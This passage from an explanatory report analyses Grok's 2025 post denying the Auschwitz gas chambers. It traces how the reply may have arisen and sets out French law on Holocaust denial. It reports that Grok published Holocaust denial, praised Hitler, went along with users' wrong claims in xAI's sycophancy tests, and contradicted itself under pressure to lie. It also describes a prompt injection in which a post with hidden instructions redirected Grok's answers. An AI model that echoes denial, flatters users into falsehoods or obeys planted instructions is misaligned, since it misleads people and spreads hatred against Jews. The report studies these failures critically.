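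Two Slovak Jews who escaped from Auschwitz, Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, described the gas chambers in a report that reached London and Washington in 1944. Robel tested the ventilation covers in 1945. Rudolf Höss, the camp's first commandant, described the gassings to interrogators in 1946. The Kraków study came out after France made Holocaust denial a crime, but before Poland did so in 1998.

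Historians have also been free to correct mistakes about Auschwitz. A Soviet commission announced in May 1945 that four million people had died there, and Poland's communist government kept this figure long after historians knew it was wrong. In 1961, the historian Raul Hilberg put the number of Jewish dead at about one million. Franciszek Piper, a historian at the Auschwitz museum, later produced the present estimate of at least 1.1 million victims in all. Green, who opposes laws against Holocaust denial, reviewed the chemistry and concluded that the deniers are wrong.

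The London case is an even better test, because Britain has no law against Holocaust denial and Irving, the denier, brought the suit. Under English libel law, Lipstadt and Penguin had to prove that what she had written was substantially true. Irving represented himself and could cross-examine their experts about the plans, the chemistry and the witnesses. Gray, the judge, wrote that he had set aside his own assumption that the evidence for the gas chambers was compelling.

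The judge agreed with Irving that the building documents contained few clear references to killing, that some witnesses had exaggerated, and that others might have invented parts of their stories. But he found that the drawings, letters, testimony and forensic results supported one another. Irving, meanwhile, backed down and admitted that the Leuchter Report was fundamentally flawed and that the SS had gassed people at Auschwitz "on some scale".

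Gray concluded that "no objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" that the gas chambers had killed hundreds of thousands of Jews. He added that establishing history was a task for historians, and that his own was to decide whether Irving had treated the evidence as a conscientious historian would. He found that Irving had not. Lipstadt and Penguin won, and in 2001 the Court of Appeal refused Irving permission to appeal.

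The career of Jean-Claude Pressac, a French pharmacist, also contradicts the idea that nobody may ask questions. Pressac began working with Faurisson around 1979 and offered him technical help. In the summer of 1980 he went back to Auschwitz hoping to show that crematorium 2 could not have worked as survivors described. The museum's staff let him study the construction office's papers, which convinced him that the gassings had taken place. He broke with Faurisson in April 1981.

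Pressac spent much of the next decade on a technical study of the gas chambers, which he published in 1989 with the support of the Nazi-hunters Beate and Serge Klarsfeld. Many historians praised his use of documents. Claude Lanzmann, the director of *Shoah*, complained that by demanding documentary proof and disregarding survivors, Pressac was accepting the deniers' terms. France outlawed Holocaust denial in 1990. In a second book, published there in 1993, Pressac estimated that about 800,000 people had died at Auschwitz. Most historians think this figure is too low, but nobody prosecuted him for it.

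## How Grok writes a public reply, and how denial can come out of it

xAI has not explained the Auschwitz post, and its cause is not publicly known. Grok blamed a "glitch", but that explanation is only generated text. xAI has, however, published some of Grok's standing instructions, a safety document about a model it released on the day of the post, and a detailed account of a similar failure four months earlier. These documents and several studies of Grok's public replies make it possible to trace a reply from the user's question to publication and see where denial could have come in.

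### The mention and the thread

By early August 2025 xAI was letting everyone on X call on Grok in public, with tighter limits for people who did not pay. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, analysed 41,735 exchanges from 15 August to 17 November, the day of the Auschwitz post. It found that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. Around 3% of the requests were in French.

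In half of these exchanges, the user called on Grok below the first layer of replies in a thread. People there were more likely to be arguing and to want a fact-check or support for their side. Many of those who wanted support began with a phrase such as "isn't it the case that". The user who asked whether the gas chambers had started out as disinfection facilities was asking a similar kind of question.

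Earlier posts in the thread are part of the model's input and can strongly affect its answer. xAI acknowledged this after Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler in July 2025. According to xAI, an update to the software around the language model caused that failure by bringing outdated instructions back into use for sixteen hours. The company looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies continued. It posted the results from Grok's account, and the independent AI researcher Simon Willison quoted them in *14 posts tagged “grok”*.

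xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post", and the last asked for engaging replies that sounded human. With these lines in place, according to xAI, Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown, including "any hate speech in the same X thread".

This is the best-documented way for Grok to produce an antisemitic reply. xAI said it had removed the outdated code and rebuilt the system, so that exact fault probably didn't cause the Auschwitz post. But the thread is still part of the input, and a language model continues the text it receives. Much of the text in the convicted denier's thread probably treated the gas chambers as an open question. It is plausible that this tipped the reply towards denial, but nobody has publicly tested the hypothesis.

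Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) found in *@GROKSET* that Grok sometimes matched a user's way of speaking. When someone swore at it while asking why a dead animal's feet were twitching in boiling water, Grok explained the muscle proteins correctly and swore back. In the same way, a question in the deniers' pseudo-technical vocabulary could get a pseudo-technical answer, which would be consistent with the calm tone of the Auschwitz post.

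### Instructions to distrust the mainstream

The input also contains the system prompt. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, the same month Grok first cast doubt on the Holocaust. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported that when a user asked how many Jews the Nazis killed, Grok gave the correct figure of six million but added that it was sceptical, because people could distort such numbers for political ends. Grok later blamed the comment on an unauthorised change and a mistake in its programming.

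xAI gave a similar explanation. In a letter to the company that July, U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers cited a company statement that linked the comment to an "unauthorized modification" and promised extra checks on Grok's prompts. The lawmakers dated the update to 14 May. They asked which tests xAI ran before releasing an update, and whether any of them measured the risk of antisemitism.

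Employees at xAI could change Grok's instructions without approval. Willison quotes Igor Babuschkin, then at the company, describing an earlier case in which someone had altered the prompt without asking anyone to confirm the change. But the unauthorised change does not fully explain what happened in May, because the authorised instructions also encouraged doubt. The prompt that xAI published that month described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model following those instructions could easily question a death toll that nearly every official source gives.

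xAI went further in early July, when it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported. The MechaHitler episode did not end this approach. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the revised prompts still told Grok to avoid simply echoing the consensus, to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media and on X. The prompt for Grok 4, the model xAI released that month, also asked for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics, The Decoder found. That may be sensible advice for a question about tax policy. If a model treats Auschwitz as a contentious topic, the same advice turns deniers into one of the parties.

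Changes to the prompt can alter Grok's answers within days. The New York Times tested this by asking Grok the same political questions under successive prompts, according to a summary by The Decoder. After xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt did not control all of them.

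xAI's documents and the press coverage establish that Grok had instructions to distrust the mainstream in the spring and summer of 2025. The November post about Auschwitz attacks the accepted "narrative", as a model with such instructions might, but their role in the post is a hypothesis. Deniers constantly make the same attack, and the model could have reproduced it from their texts or from the thread without any such instructions in its prompt.

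Reading the published prompts would not settle why Grok posted the denial. SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, keeps a public repository of instructions for its chat assistant and the @grok account. In July, Willison first guessed that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the MechaHitler posts. Two days later, xAI blamed other lines, including the one about offending people, which was missing from the published history. Willison attributed the omission to xAI updating the repository by hand and suggested automating the updates.

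Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in the prompt from the answers alone. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, put the same questions to a chatbot several times on two occasions and converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the vectors from each occasion, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and measured how closely the averages pointed in the same direction:

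s = cos(μ₁, μ₂)

They then shuffled the answers to each question between the two groups many times and recalculated *s*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a similarity as low as the real one, they concluded that the prompt had changed. In a trial with Grok 4 and a real Grok prompt, the method sorted all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without.

Someone who had been questioning Grok regularly in the autumn of 2025 could have used this method to look for a shift before 17 November. The method would not have revealed the new wording. A change of model could also have caused a shift, and xAI was introducing a new model that month.

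### What a live search can bring in

Grok can search X and the web while preparing an answer. In February 2025 Willison observed that Grok 3 apparently looked for relevant posts every time it replied, which let strangers tamper with its answers. One user published a post containing a made-up phrase and hidden instructions. When anyone used the phrase in a question, Grok answered with a haiku praising an AI company.

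Search also caused trouble without any such trick. In July, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave "MechaHitler" as its name. xAI then told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, an instruction that would not help with a question about Auschwitz.

Deniers write at length about ventilation, cyanide residues and the plans of the crematoria, so a search for those terms in French might well return their pages. A chatbot can treat such a page as an ordinary source. Jewish Louisville's *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* quotes a researcher who gave an unnamed AI model a prompt about the Holocaust and got an answer citing an antisemitic article in The Unz Review. The "controversial independent analyses" that Grok mentioned without naming could have come from a search like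 this or from its training.

### Which model was serving X

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, the same day as the Auschwitz post. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced that the model was available to all users on X, on Grok's website and in its phone apps. Preliminary versions had been handling a growing share of real traffic, including on X, from 1 to 14 November.

Grok 4.1 was therefore available on X that day, but it may not have written the post. The announcement describes what users could select in a menu or get through an automatic setting, and does not specify which model answered for the @grok account. The post could also have come from Grok 4, which Mei and colleagues name as the current version at the time of their study, or from Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model from September.

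The difference could matter, because some versions work through a problem before answering and others respond at once. xAI acknowledged in its announcement that fast models with search tools are prone to factual errors, since they reason less and can run only a few searches. It said that Grok 4.1 made significantly fewer errors than Grok 4 Fast on real user questions. Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 13,000 public replies an hour from Grok. That volume is a good reason to use a fast model, but it does not prove that xAI used one.

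### Denial in the training data

Whichever model wrote the post had almost certainly processed some Holocaust denial in training. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a safety document dated 17 November, lists the training data as public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and text generated by xAI. xAI removes duplicates and filters the data for quality and safety, but the card does not describe what the filters exclude. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, gave xAI zero on whether it discloses which of its products' user data it trains on. Grok was also trained on data from X, where deniers post freely enough that Grok has been replying to them.

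*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) explains how such material can resurface. A language model does not check the words it predicts against what historians have established. Unless its developers steer it away from denial, it may repeat denial as readily as other errors in its data.

Grok's training data presumably contains far more accurate history than denial, and a plain question about Auschwitz usually gets an accurate answer. But a question that mentions crematorium plans, typhus and disinfection closely resembles the opening of a denier's web page, and a model trained on many such pages may continue with the rest of the argument. This would explain how the same system could deny the gas chambers in one reply and describe them correctly in another. It is an inference from how language models work, and xAI has not confirmed it.

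### Going along with the user

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Musk described something like it in July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He said xAI was dealing with the problem.

The model card suggests that sycophancy got worse between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. xAI tested the models with factual questions to which the user proposed a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it answered directly. The card nevertheless reports that training against sycophancy had reduced it, presumably compared with an earlier stage of Grok 4.1.

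Grok 4.1 also did slightly worse than Grok 4 on a test of honesty under pressure. In the test, a model answers the same question in a neutral setting and in one that gives it a reason to lie. Grok 4's answer under pressure contradicted its neutral answer on 43% of the questions, compared with 49% and 46% for the two versions of Grok 4.1.

xAI's training methods may have contributed. It had tuned Grok 4.1 for personality and helpfulness, using other AI models as judges, and in blind comparisons on live traffic people preferred its answers to the previous model's about 65% of the time. People often like being agreed with, so a model trained to please can become more sycophantic. The card does not test this explanation.

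These figures make it quite plausible that a leading question caused the Auschwitz post, particularly if Grok 4.1 wrote it. They come from xAI, which had no reason to make its new model look compliant. But the test used ordinary factual questions, and a model that goes along with a leading question about sodium bicarbonate might not do so with one about the Holocaust.

In real exchanges, however, Mei and colleagues observed little sycophancy and saw Grok defend its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". When Grok would not entertain their views, often about Jews, some users accused X of censoring it. The researchers did not measure how often sycophancy occurred, and nearly all their data predates the public release of Grok 4.1.

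### Filters and publication

A filter can block a request before it reaches the model or stop an answer before publication. The model card describes input filters for "specific classes of sensitive requests" and gives biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples. Hate speech and Holocaust denial are not among them, though the list may be incomplete. The card does not mention a filter on Grok's answers, although xAI's July statement referred to banning hate speech before Grok posts.

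Even a working hate-speech filter could have missed the Auschwitz post, which contained no slurs, threats or insults. To recognise it as denial, a filter would need to detect that a claim about ventilation and cyanide amounted to denying the murders, which is harder than spotting abuse.

Grok's refusal training was not much of a barrier either. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, but to answer sensitive or controversial questions. A user who asks about the history of a building at Auschwitz shows no such intent, even if a court agrees with the prosecutors that Grok's answer was illegal.

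The exchange was in French, which may have made Grok's safeguards less effective. xAI tested refusals with several thousand harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but not French. Grok 4.1 complied with 5% to 7% of them. xAI admitted that, because of an error, its earlier model cards had reported results for the English prompts only. If an older model wrote the Auschwitz post, xAI had published no refusal results for it in any language but English. xAI's published tests therefore could not have shown whether Grok's safeguards were weaker in French.

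After filtering, the reply appears under Grok's name. Grok posts 13,000 replies an hour, too many for any team to read beforehand, so a bad answer that gets past the filtering software stays public until someone notices. Mei and colleagues checked Grok's replies after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer, while the Auschwitz post had a million views at about the same age.

### Tests on antisemitism and conspiracy theories

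The most relevant comparison of chatbots is *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Between August and October 2025, researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models on 37 topics, using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images. Human and AI evaluators scored the models on whether they recognised and countered harmful claims.

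Grok scored lowest of the AI models that researchers tested, with 21 points out of 100, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. Anthropic's Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49 and Llama 31. In one test, the researchers gave the models an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary and talking points in support of it. Models earned more points for refusing and explaining why, and fewer for complying.

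Grok's score of 21 combines results on bias against Jews, bias against Zionism and extremism of various kinds, so it does not mean that Grok denied the Holocaust in 79% of its answers. People who disagree with the ADL about what counts as anti-Zionist bias may dispute part of the score. The six models as a group did better on Holocaust denial and traditional stereotypes than on the other material.

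Grok's results also varied with the type of conversation. It largely passed the survey questions, Gizmodo reported, but Tom's Guide noted that it had trouble keeping track of context in longer exchanges and analysing harmful documents and images. A public thread on X is more like those harder tests than like a survey. The survey result also fits the accurate answers that Grok gave the Associated Press in the week of the Auschwitz post. The ADL finished testing before xAI began trying out Grok 4.1, so its results apply to an earlier model.

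In an older test, conducted in November 2024 for *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) questioned chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, including the Kennedy assassination, the 9/11 attacks and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. The test did not cover the Holocaust. The researchers posed as a casually curious user and mixed neutral questions with leading ones, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The chatbots included Grok-2 Mini in its ordinary form and in an "edgy" setting called Fun Mode.

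The researchers found that safeguards varied widely between chatbots and topics. Companies seemed to guard best against answers that would look racist, and also took particular care over national traumas such as 9/11. If that holds for the Holocaust, open hatred of Jews may be more likely to trigger a safeguard than a technical argument about the gas chambers. Both versions of Grok in the study were a year old when the Auschwitz post appeared, and all the questions were in English.

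The best evidence on how language affects chatbots' answers about wartime atrocities comes from an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues. They asked three chatbots 74 questions about Second World War massacres in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from experts. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. Google's Bard gave wrong answers in Russian almost twice as often as in English or Ukrainian. On general questions about the Holocaust, Bard and ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time in English, while Bing Chat was right only around 20% of the time in Russian.

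This audit did not include Grok or French. It dates from September 2023, more than two years before the Auschwitz post, so the three chatbot versions it tested were out of date by then. The researchers asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The audit does show that a chatbot's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in another language. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Grok performs worse in French, but the audit does not establish this.

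In November 2025, the same month as the Auschwitz post, Grok also made false claims about the victims of the 2015 attack on the Bataclan, the Paris concert hall where Islamist gunmen killed 90 people. Without a technical account like the one xAI gave in July, it is impossible to tell whether these claims and the Auschwitz post had the same cause.

In a more recent test, which covered news rather than history, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. xAI has since released at least one newer model, described in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, so testing today's Grok would show little about the version that wrote the Auschwitz post.

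### What one viral post can show about error rates

The Auschwitz post shows that Grok could publish Holocaust denial in French, and that whatever safeguards xAI had did not stop it. The post doesn't show how often this happened, because people shared it for being shocking and rarely share Grok's dull, correct answers.

Grok posts so many replies that a single case is even harder to interpret. Mei and colleagues' hourly average is equivalent to about 2.2 million replies a week. If one in a million contained Holocaust denial, Grok would still publish about two such posts a week, and most would probably go unnoticed.

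Migliarini and colleagues' collection of 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025 gives a rough idea of how rare openly offensive replies are. The researchers ran Grok's replies through a program that detects toxic language, and it flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Most were obscene or insulting, often because a user had asked Grok to play a character or had sworn first.

That figure is almost useless for measuring denial, because the program looks for abusive language and the Auschwitz post had none. It found no attacks on people's identity, although the collection covers the July days when Grok was praising Hitler. The researchers were then sampling about 150 conversations every six hours, so they would have only around 400 from the sixteen hours of the failure. They treat 0.09% as a minimum because X may also have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them.

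None of these studies measured how often Grok produces denial when someone asks it a leading question about the gas chambers, in French, beneath a denier's post. That figure would be more useful than an average over all of Grok's replies, which would not be very informative because most users ask about football, politics or the name of a song.

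## The French offence of contesting crimes against humanity

The Paris prosecutor's office is treating the Auschwitz post as a suspected case of contesting crimes against humanity (*contestation de crime contre l'humanité*), the offence under which France prosecutes Holocaust denial. Article 24 bis of the press law of 29 July 1881 defines the offence. Parliament added the article through the Gayssot Act, named after its sponsor, the Communist deputy Jean-Claude Gayssot. The Act, published on Légifrance as *Loi n° 90-615 du 13 juillet 1990* (1990), opens with a general ban on discrimination based on ethnicity, nation, race or religion.

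By 1990, France already punished incitement to racial hatred, racial defamation and the glorification of crimes against humanity. These laws were not enough because deniers often wrote cautiously enough to escape conviction, according to a 1990 Senate report that the deputy Caroline Yadan (2026) quotes in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*. Grok's post uses similarly cautious wording in discussing ventilation and residues.

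Robert Faurisson was the best known of these writers. He taught literature at the Sorbonne until 1973 and then at the University of Lyon, where he lost his chair in 1991, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Communication No. 550/1993*. Faurisson accepted that the Nazis had used gas in the camps for disinfection but denied that they had used it to kill people, which is essentially the same claim that Grok posted in 2025.

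### The elements of the offence

*Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016), a ruling by France's Constitutional Council, quotes the part of the article that applies to the Holocaust. That part punishes people who have publicly "contested" the existence of one or more crimes against humanity of the kind tried at Nuremberg. A prosecutor has to prove four things.

The first requirement is that the expression was public. Article 23 of the press law lists the means of expression that qualify, from speeches and posters to any electronic communication with the public. A publicly visible reply on X easily qualifies, but the same answer in a private chat with Grok probably would not.

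Under Article 24 bis, the denial must also concern crimes against humanity as defined in the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which include murder, extermination and deportation of civilians. The people responsible must have belonged to an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, or a French or international court must have found them guilty. The tribunal declared the SS criminal in 1946, and the SS ran Auschwitz, so this element should be easy to prove.

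The third element is the act of contesting, which the article does not define. The last is the accused's state of mind, which the article does not mention. French criminal law requires intent for a *délit* unless a statute provides otherwise, so judges look for signs of bad faith in what the accused said or wrote. Yadan quotes the law professor Evan Raschel, who finds that the courts demand very little on this point. They require only that the accused knew they were publishing a denialist statement, not that they wanted to stir up racism.

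The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. The court can also order the display or publication of its judgment. Since 2021, public officials who commit the offence in the course of their duties have faced up to three years and €75,000.

In 2017 parliament extended the article to other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and to slavery, if a French or international court has convicted someone of the crime. The article already covered the crimes at Auschwitz before this change.

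### Time limits and procedure

French prosecutors normally have six years to act on a *délit*. They have three months for most press offences, but parliament has raised this to one year for Holocaust denial and racist speech. For online text, the year runs from the day it first appeared, so the limit for the Auschwitz post would have expired in November 2026 if nothing had interrupted it. However, the judges took over the case in May, and each investigative step they take starts a new year. The time limit should not be an obstacle unless a procedural error invalidates one of the earlier steps.

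Such errors are a risk in press cases. A summons to trial must specify the words at issue, classify the offence and cite the relevant article, or a court can annul it. In a judicial investigation, the prosecutor's opening request must set out the accusation with similar precision. The court cannot later substitute a better-fitting offence. If it decided that the post was incitement to hatred rather than denial, it could convict of incitement only if the prosecutor had included that offence from the start.

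The press law also lets certain associations join a prosecution for denial as civil parties, so they can take part in the case and seek damages. On 20 November 2025, LDH and SOS Racisme announced a joint complaint over the post, naming this offence.

A government bill introduced in July, the Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (2026), would replace "contested" in the law with "denied, minimised or trivialised in an outrageous manner". It would also allow courts to convict companies of the offence and punish hosts that failed to remove obvious denial within 24 hours of an official request. Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l'antisémitisme* (2026) reported that the Senate would debate the bill on 14 December. France does not apply harsher criminal laws to earlier acts, so the courts would still have to judge the Auschwitz post under the existing text.

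### What counts as contesting

The courts have interpreted the word "contest" broadly. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* lists outright denial, casting doubt, minimisation, and claims that are disguised or only insinuated. Most of these categories come from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, whose rulings Yadan summarises.

In 1997 the court ruled that questioning how many people died in a particular camp is not an offence in itself, but that outrageously reducing the number in bad faith is. This helps explain why Jean-Claude Pressac could publish a low estimate for Auschwitz without being prosecuted.

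A ruling from 2000 is closer to Grok's case. The court held that denial is still punishable when its author presents it as doubt, insinuation or a search for some supposed historical truth. Adopting the tone of a technical report therefore does not make denial lawful.

Later cases concerned people who did not deny the killings outright. In 2018 the court ruled that calling the gas chambers a "detail" of the history of the war was outrageous minimisation. In 2020 it ruled against someone who had called the Vel d'Hiv round-up a minor episode of the deportations. French police had arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in that round-up, in July 1942. The accused had pointed out that the police were not a criminal organisation under the Nuremberg judgment. The court replied that it was enough that convicted people or members of such organisations had decided on or organised the crime.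 In 2021 it also applied the article to statements that trivialised the victims' suffering and their living conditions in the camps.

Judges may look beyond the words of a statement. In *Pourvoi n° 22-83.959* (2023), the Cour de cassation overturned the acquittal of Éric Zemmour, a far-right politician who had said on television that Marshal Pétain saved French Jews. It held that trial judges must assess the meaning and scope of a statement, using outside evidence if the parties raise it and it is needed. In Grok's case, judges could therefore consider the user's question and the convicted denier's post at the top of the thread.

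### Applying the law to the Auschwitz post

The sentence about cyanide fits the offence best. Grok described the residues as compatible with decontamination "mais pas avec des gazages homicides répétés" ("but not with repeated homicidal gassings"). Calling the residues tiny only describes a measurement, but the conclusion is an explicit denial, because the SS did repeatedly murder people with gas at Auschwitz. Even if a defence lawyer argued that "repeated" leaves room for an occasional gassing, reducing about a million murders to a few isolated incidents would clearly be outrageous minimisation.

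The sentence about the buildings is almost as clear. In the French original, it describes facilities designed to kill lice and ventilated for that purpose "plutôt qu'à des exécutions massives" (rather than for mass executions). By contrasting disinfection with mass executions, the sentence implies that the executions did not take place there. If it had described only the buildings' original purpose, it could have been an ordinary mistake about architecture. Under the ruling of 2000, the denial does not have to be direct.

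Grok's reference to "controversial independent analyses" does little to help either side's case. The post adopted the deniers' conclusions, even though the phrase could suggest that it was only reporting a dispute. The courts also treat a show of scholarly doubt as a common form of denial.

The closing passage, about laws, one-sided education and a taboo, is the most legally debatable part of the post. In France, people may criticise the Gayssot Act, as some members of parliament did when they debated it, and complain about how schools teach history. On its own, the passage does not deny a crime, but it comes close when it calls the history of the gas chambers a "narrative" that persists through suppression, which insinuates that free inquiry would discredit that history. A court could reasonably treat the passage as confirming the meaning of the earlier sentences, but the passage alone would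 be a weak basis for a conviction.

One objection to the whole case, that the post denied a method of murder at one place rather than the genocide itself, is unlikely to succeed. The article covers the denial of "one or more" crimes, and the gassings at Auschwitz were themselves crimes against humanity. In April 1991 a Paris court convicted Faurisson under the article for denying the gas chambers and the policy of extermination in a magazine interview.

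Grok's later, accurate replies do not undo the offence, because a press offence is complete once the statement is published. A court might take the replies into account when sentencing.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the Gayssot Act object that it lets the state establish an official truth and punish people who dispute it. This objection has never come only from deniers. Senator Jacques Thyraud raised it in 1990, and in 2005 nineteen prominent historians and writers called for the repeal of provisions in several French laws about history, including the Gayssot Act. Pierre Vidal-Naquet, who signed the appeal, had written one of the best-known refutations of Faurisson, and the Nazis had murdered his parents at Auschwitz. Critics also object that the article punishes the statement itself, without requiring proof that it incited anyone to hatred.

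Faurisson took the objection to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that considers complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996), the committee found that France had not violated his freedom of expression. It reasoned that his statements were likely to create or strengthen antisemitic feeling, and that the conviction protected the right of Jews to live without fear of antisemitism. The committee also saw nothing in the case to refute France's argument that Holocaust denial was the main vehicle of antisemitism.

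The committee reviewed only Faurisson's conviction, not the Act itself, and accepted that other prosecutions under such broad wording might violate the Covenant. In a separate opinion, three members criticised the Act because liability did not depend on the author's intent or on whether the text tended to incite antisemitism. They agreed with the result because, in their view, the French courts had effectively examined both questions in Faurisson's case.

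The committee took a stricter position in 2011, when it declared in a new general comment on freedom of expression that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. It cited the Faurisson case in a footnote but did not explain how the new position could be reconciled with its decision in that case. General comments carry weight as interpretations of the Covenant, but they do not bind French judges, who have continued to apply the article.

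In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights declared inadmissible an application from Roger Garaudy, a French philosopher whom French courts had convicted over a book denying the Holocaust. The court held that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust is not historical research, because its aim is to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse the victims of falsifying history. Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars people from using its rights to destroy the rights of others, so Garaudy could not rely on the Convention's protection of free speech to defend his denial.

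This approach is unusually strict, and the court has not extended it to every atrocity. In 2015 it ruled against Switzerland for convicting Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician who had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". It explained that it had always presumed Holocaust denial to be incitement to hatred because of history and context. For other atrocities, a state must prove incitement from the circumstances. The presumption makes it harder to challenge a prosecution over Auschwitz, but it also means nobody has to show that a particular statement did harm.

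The Constitutional Council did not rule on the article until 25 years after the Act, partly because the Cour de cassation had declined to refer earlier challenges. Vincent Reynouard, a convicted Holocaust denier, obtained a referral in October 2015. The Cour de cassation considered his question serious because the article singled out one group of crimes.

In January 2016 the Council upheld the article. It held that denying these crimes is in itself racist and antisemitic, and that parliament may punish it as an abuse of free speech that harms public order and other people's rights. It found the restriction necessary and proportionate because the article covers only explicit or implicit denial and outrageous minimisation of a limited set of crimes. It also found that the article did not prevent historical debate. The Council rejected the complaint of unequal treatment, holding that parliament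 could treat the denial of Nazi crimes differently from the denial of other crimes.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Communiqué de presse* (2012) reports that the Council struck down a law against denying genocides recognised by French law, because Parliament could not recognise a crime itself and then punish people for disputing it. In January 2017 the Council also rejected part of the extension of the offence to other atrocities, because it would have applied even where no court had convicted anyone. The Council's answer to the objection that the offence imposes an official truth therefore depends heavily on courts, rather than politicians, having established the crimes. That answer is stronger for Auschwitz than for most historical events, because the evidence has been examined in several trials.

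Yadan also cites Raschel's observation that prosecutors mostly use the article against internet agitators, not academics. This is reassuring about its use so far, but it does not answer the objection in principle.

### The contrast with the United States

An American court would almost certainly dismiss the same charge against a person who had written the post. The First Amendment has no exception for Holocaust denial or for hate speech in general. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish people for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if they intend to provoke imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A false account of ventilation at Auschwitz does not meet that standard.

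Falsehood alone is not enough to make speech punishable in the United States either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. American law does punish some falsehoods, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, but denying a historical event fits none of these categories.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did. Even if the output were unprotected, American prosecutors would need a law against Holocaust denial, and the United States has none. This difference between French and American law has practical consequences for a case against American companies, and the US authorities have refused to assist the French investigation.

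### The problem of intent

Intent is the hardest of the four elements to apply to a machine. French judges can usually infer a human author's intent from the text, because someone who writes that cyanide residues rule out repeated gassings knows what they are denying.

That inference does not hold for Grok's post, because a language model generated the words and it is very unlikely that any employee read them before publication. French law does not treat software as a person who can form criminal intent or be sentenced. The wording can therefore establish that the post is Holocaust denial, but not that anyone knowingly published it.

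Under the courts' low standard, prosecutors need not prove hatred of Jews or a wish to spread it, but someone must still have been aware of the statement. People at X or xAI may well have learned of the post during the two days or more that it stayed online. However, the test was designed for people who knowingly publish a text, and it is uncertain whether leaving one up after learning of it would satisfy that test. It is also unclear whose knowledge should count, since the user asked the question, xAI built and instructed the model, and X displayed the answer.

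## Who can be held responsible for a chatbot's words

French press law lists, in order, the people who must answer for a publication, so prosecutors don't have to work out whose idea a text was, and someone is responsible even for an unsigned article. For electronic publications, the order is set by Article 93-3 of a 1982 law on audiovisual communication, which applies to Holocaust denial and the other offences in the press law. Parliament wrote the article for broadcasters and later adapted it to websites. It assumed that a person had composed the words, but a chatbot generated the Auschwitz post.

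### The order of liability

The publication director (*directeur de la publication*) is the first person in line to be held responsible. When a company publishes an online service, the director is the company's legal representative. Directors have a duty to check what they publish, so French courts presume that they knew the contents and rarely excuse those who did not read them. If this rule applied to Grok, it would largely solve the problem of intent, because a prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone had read the Auschwitz post before it went online.

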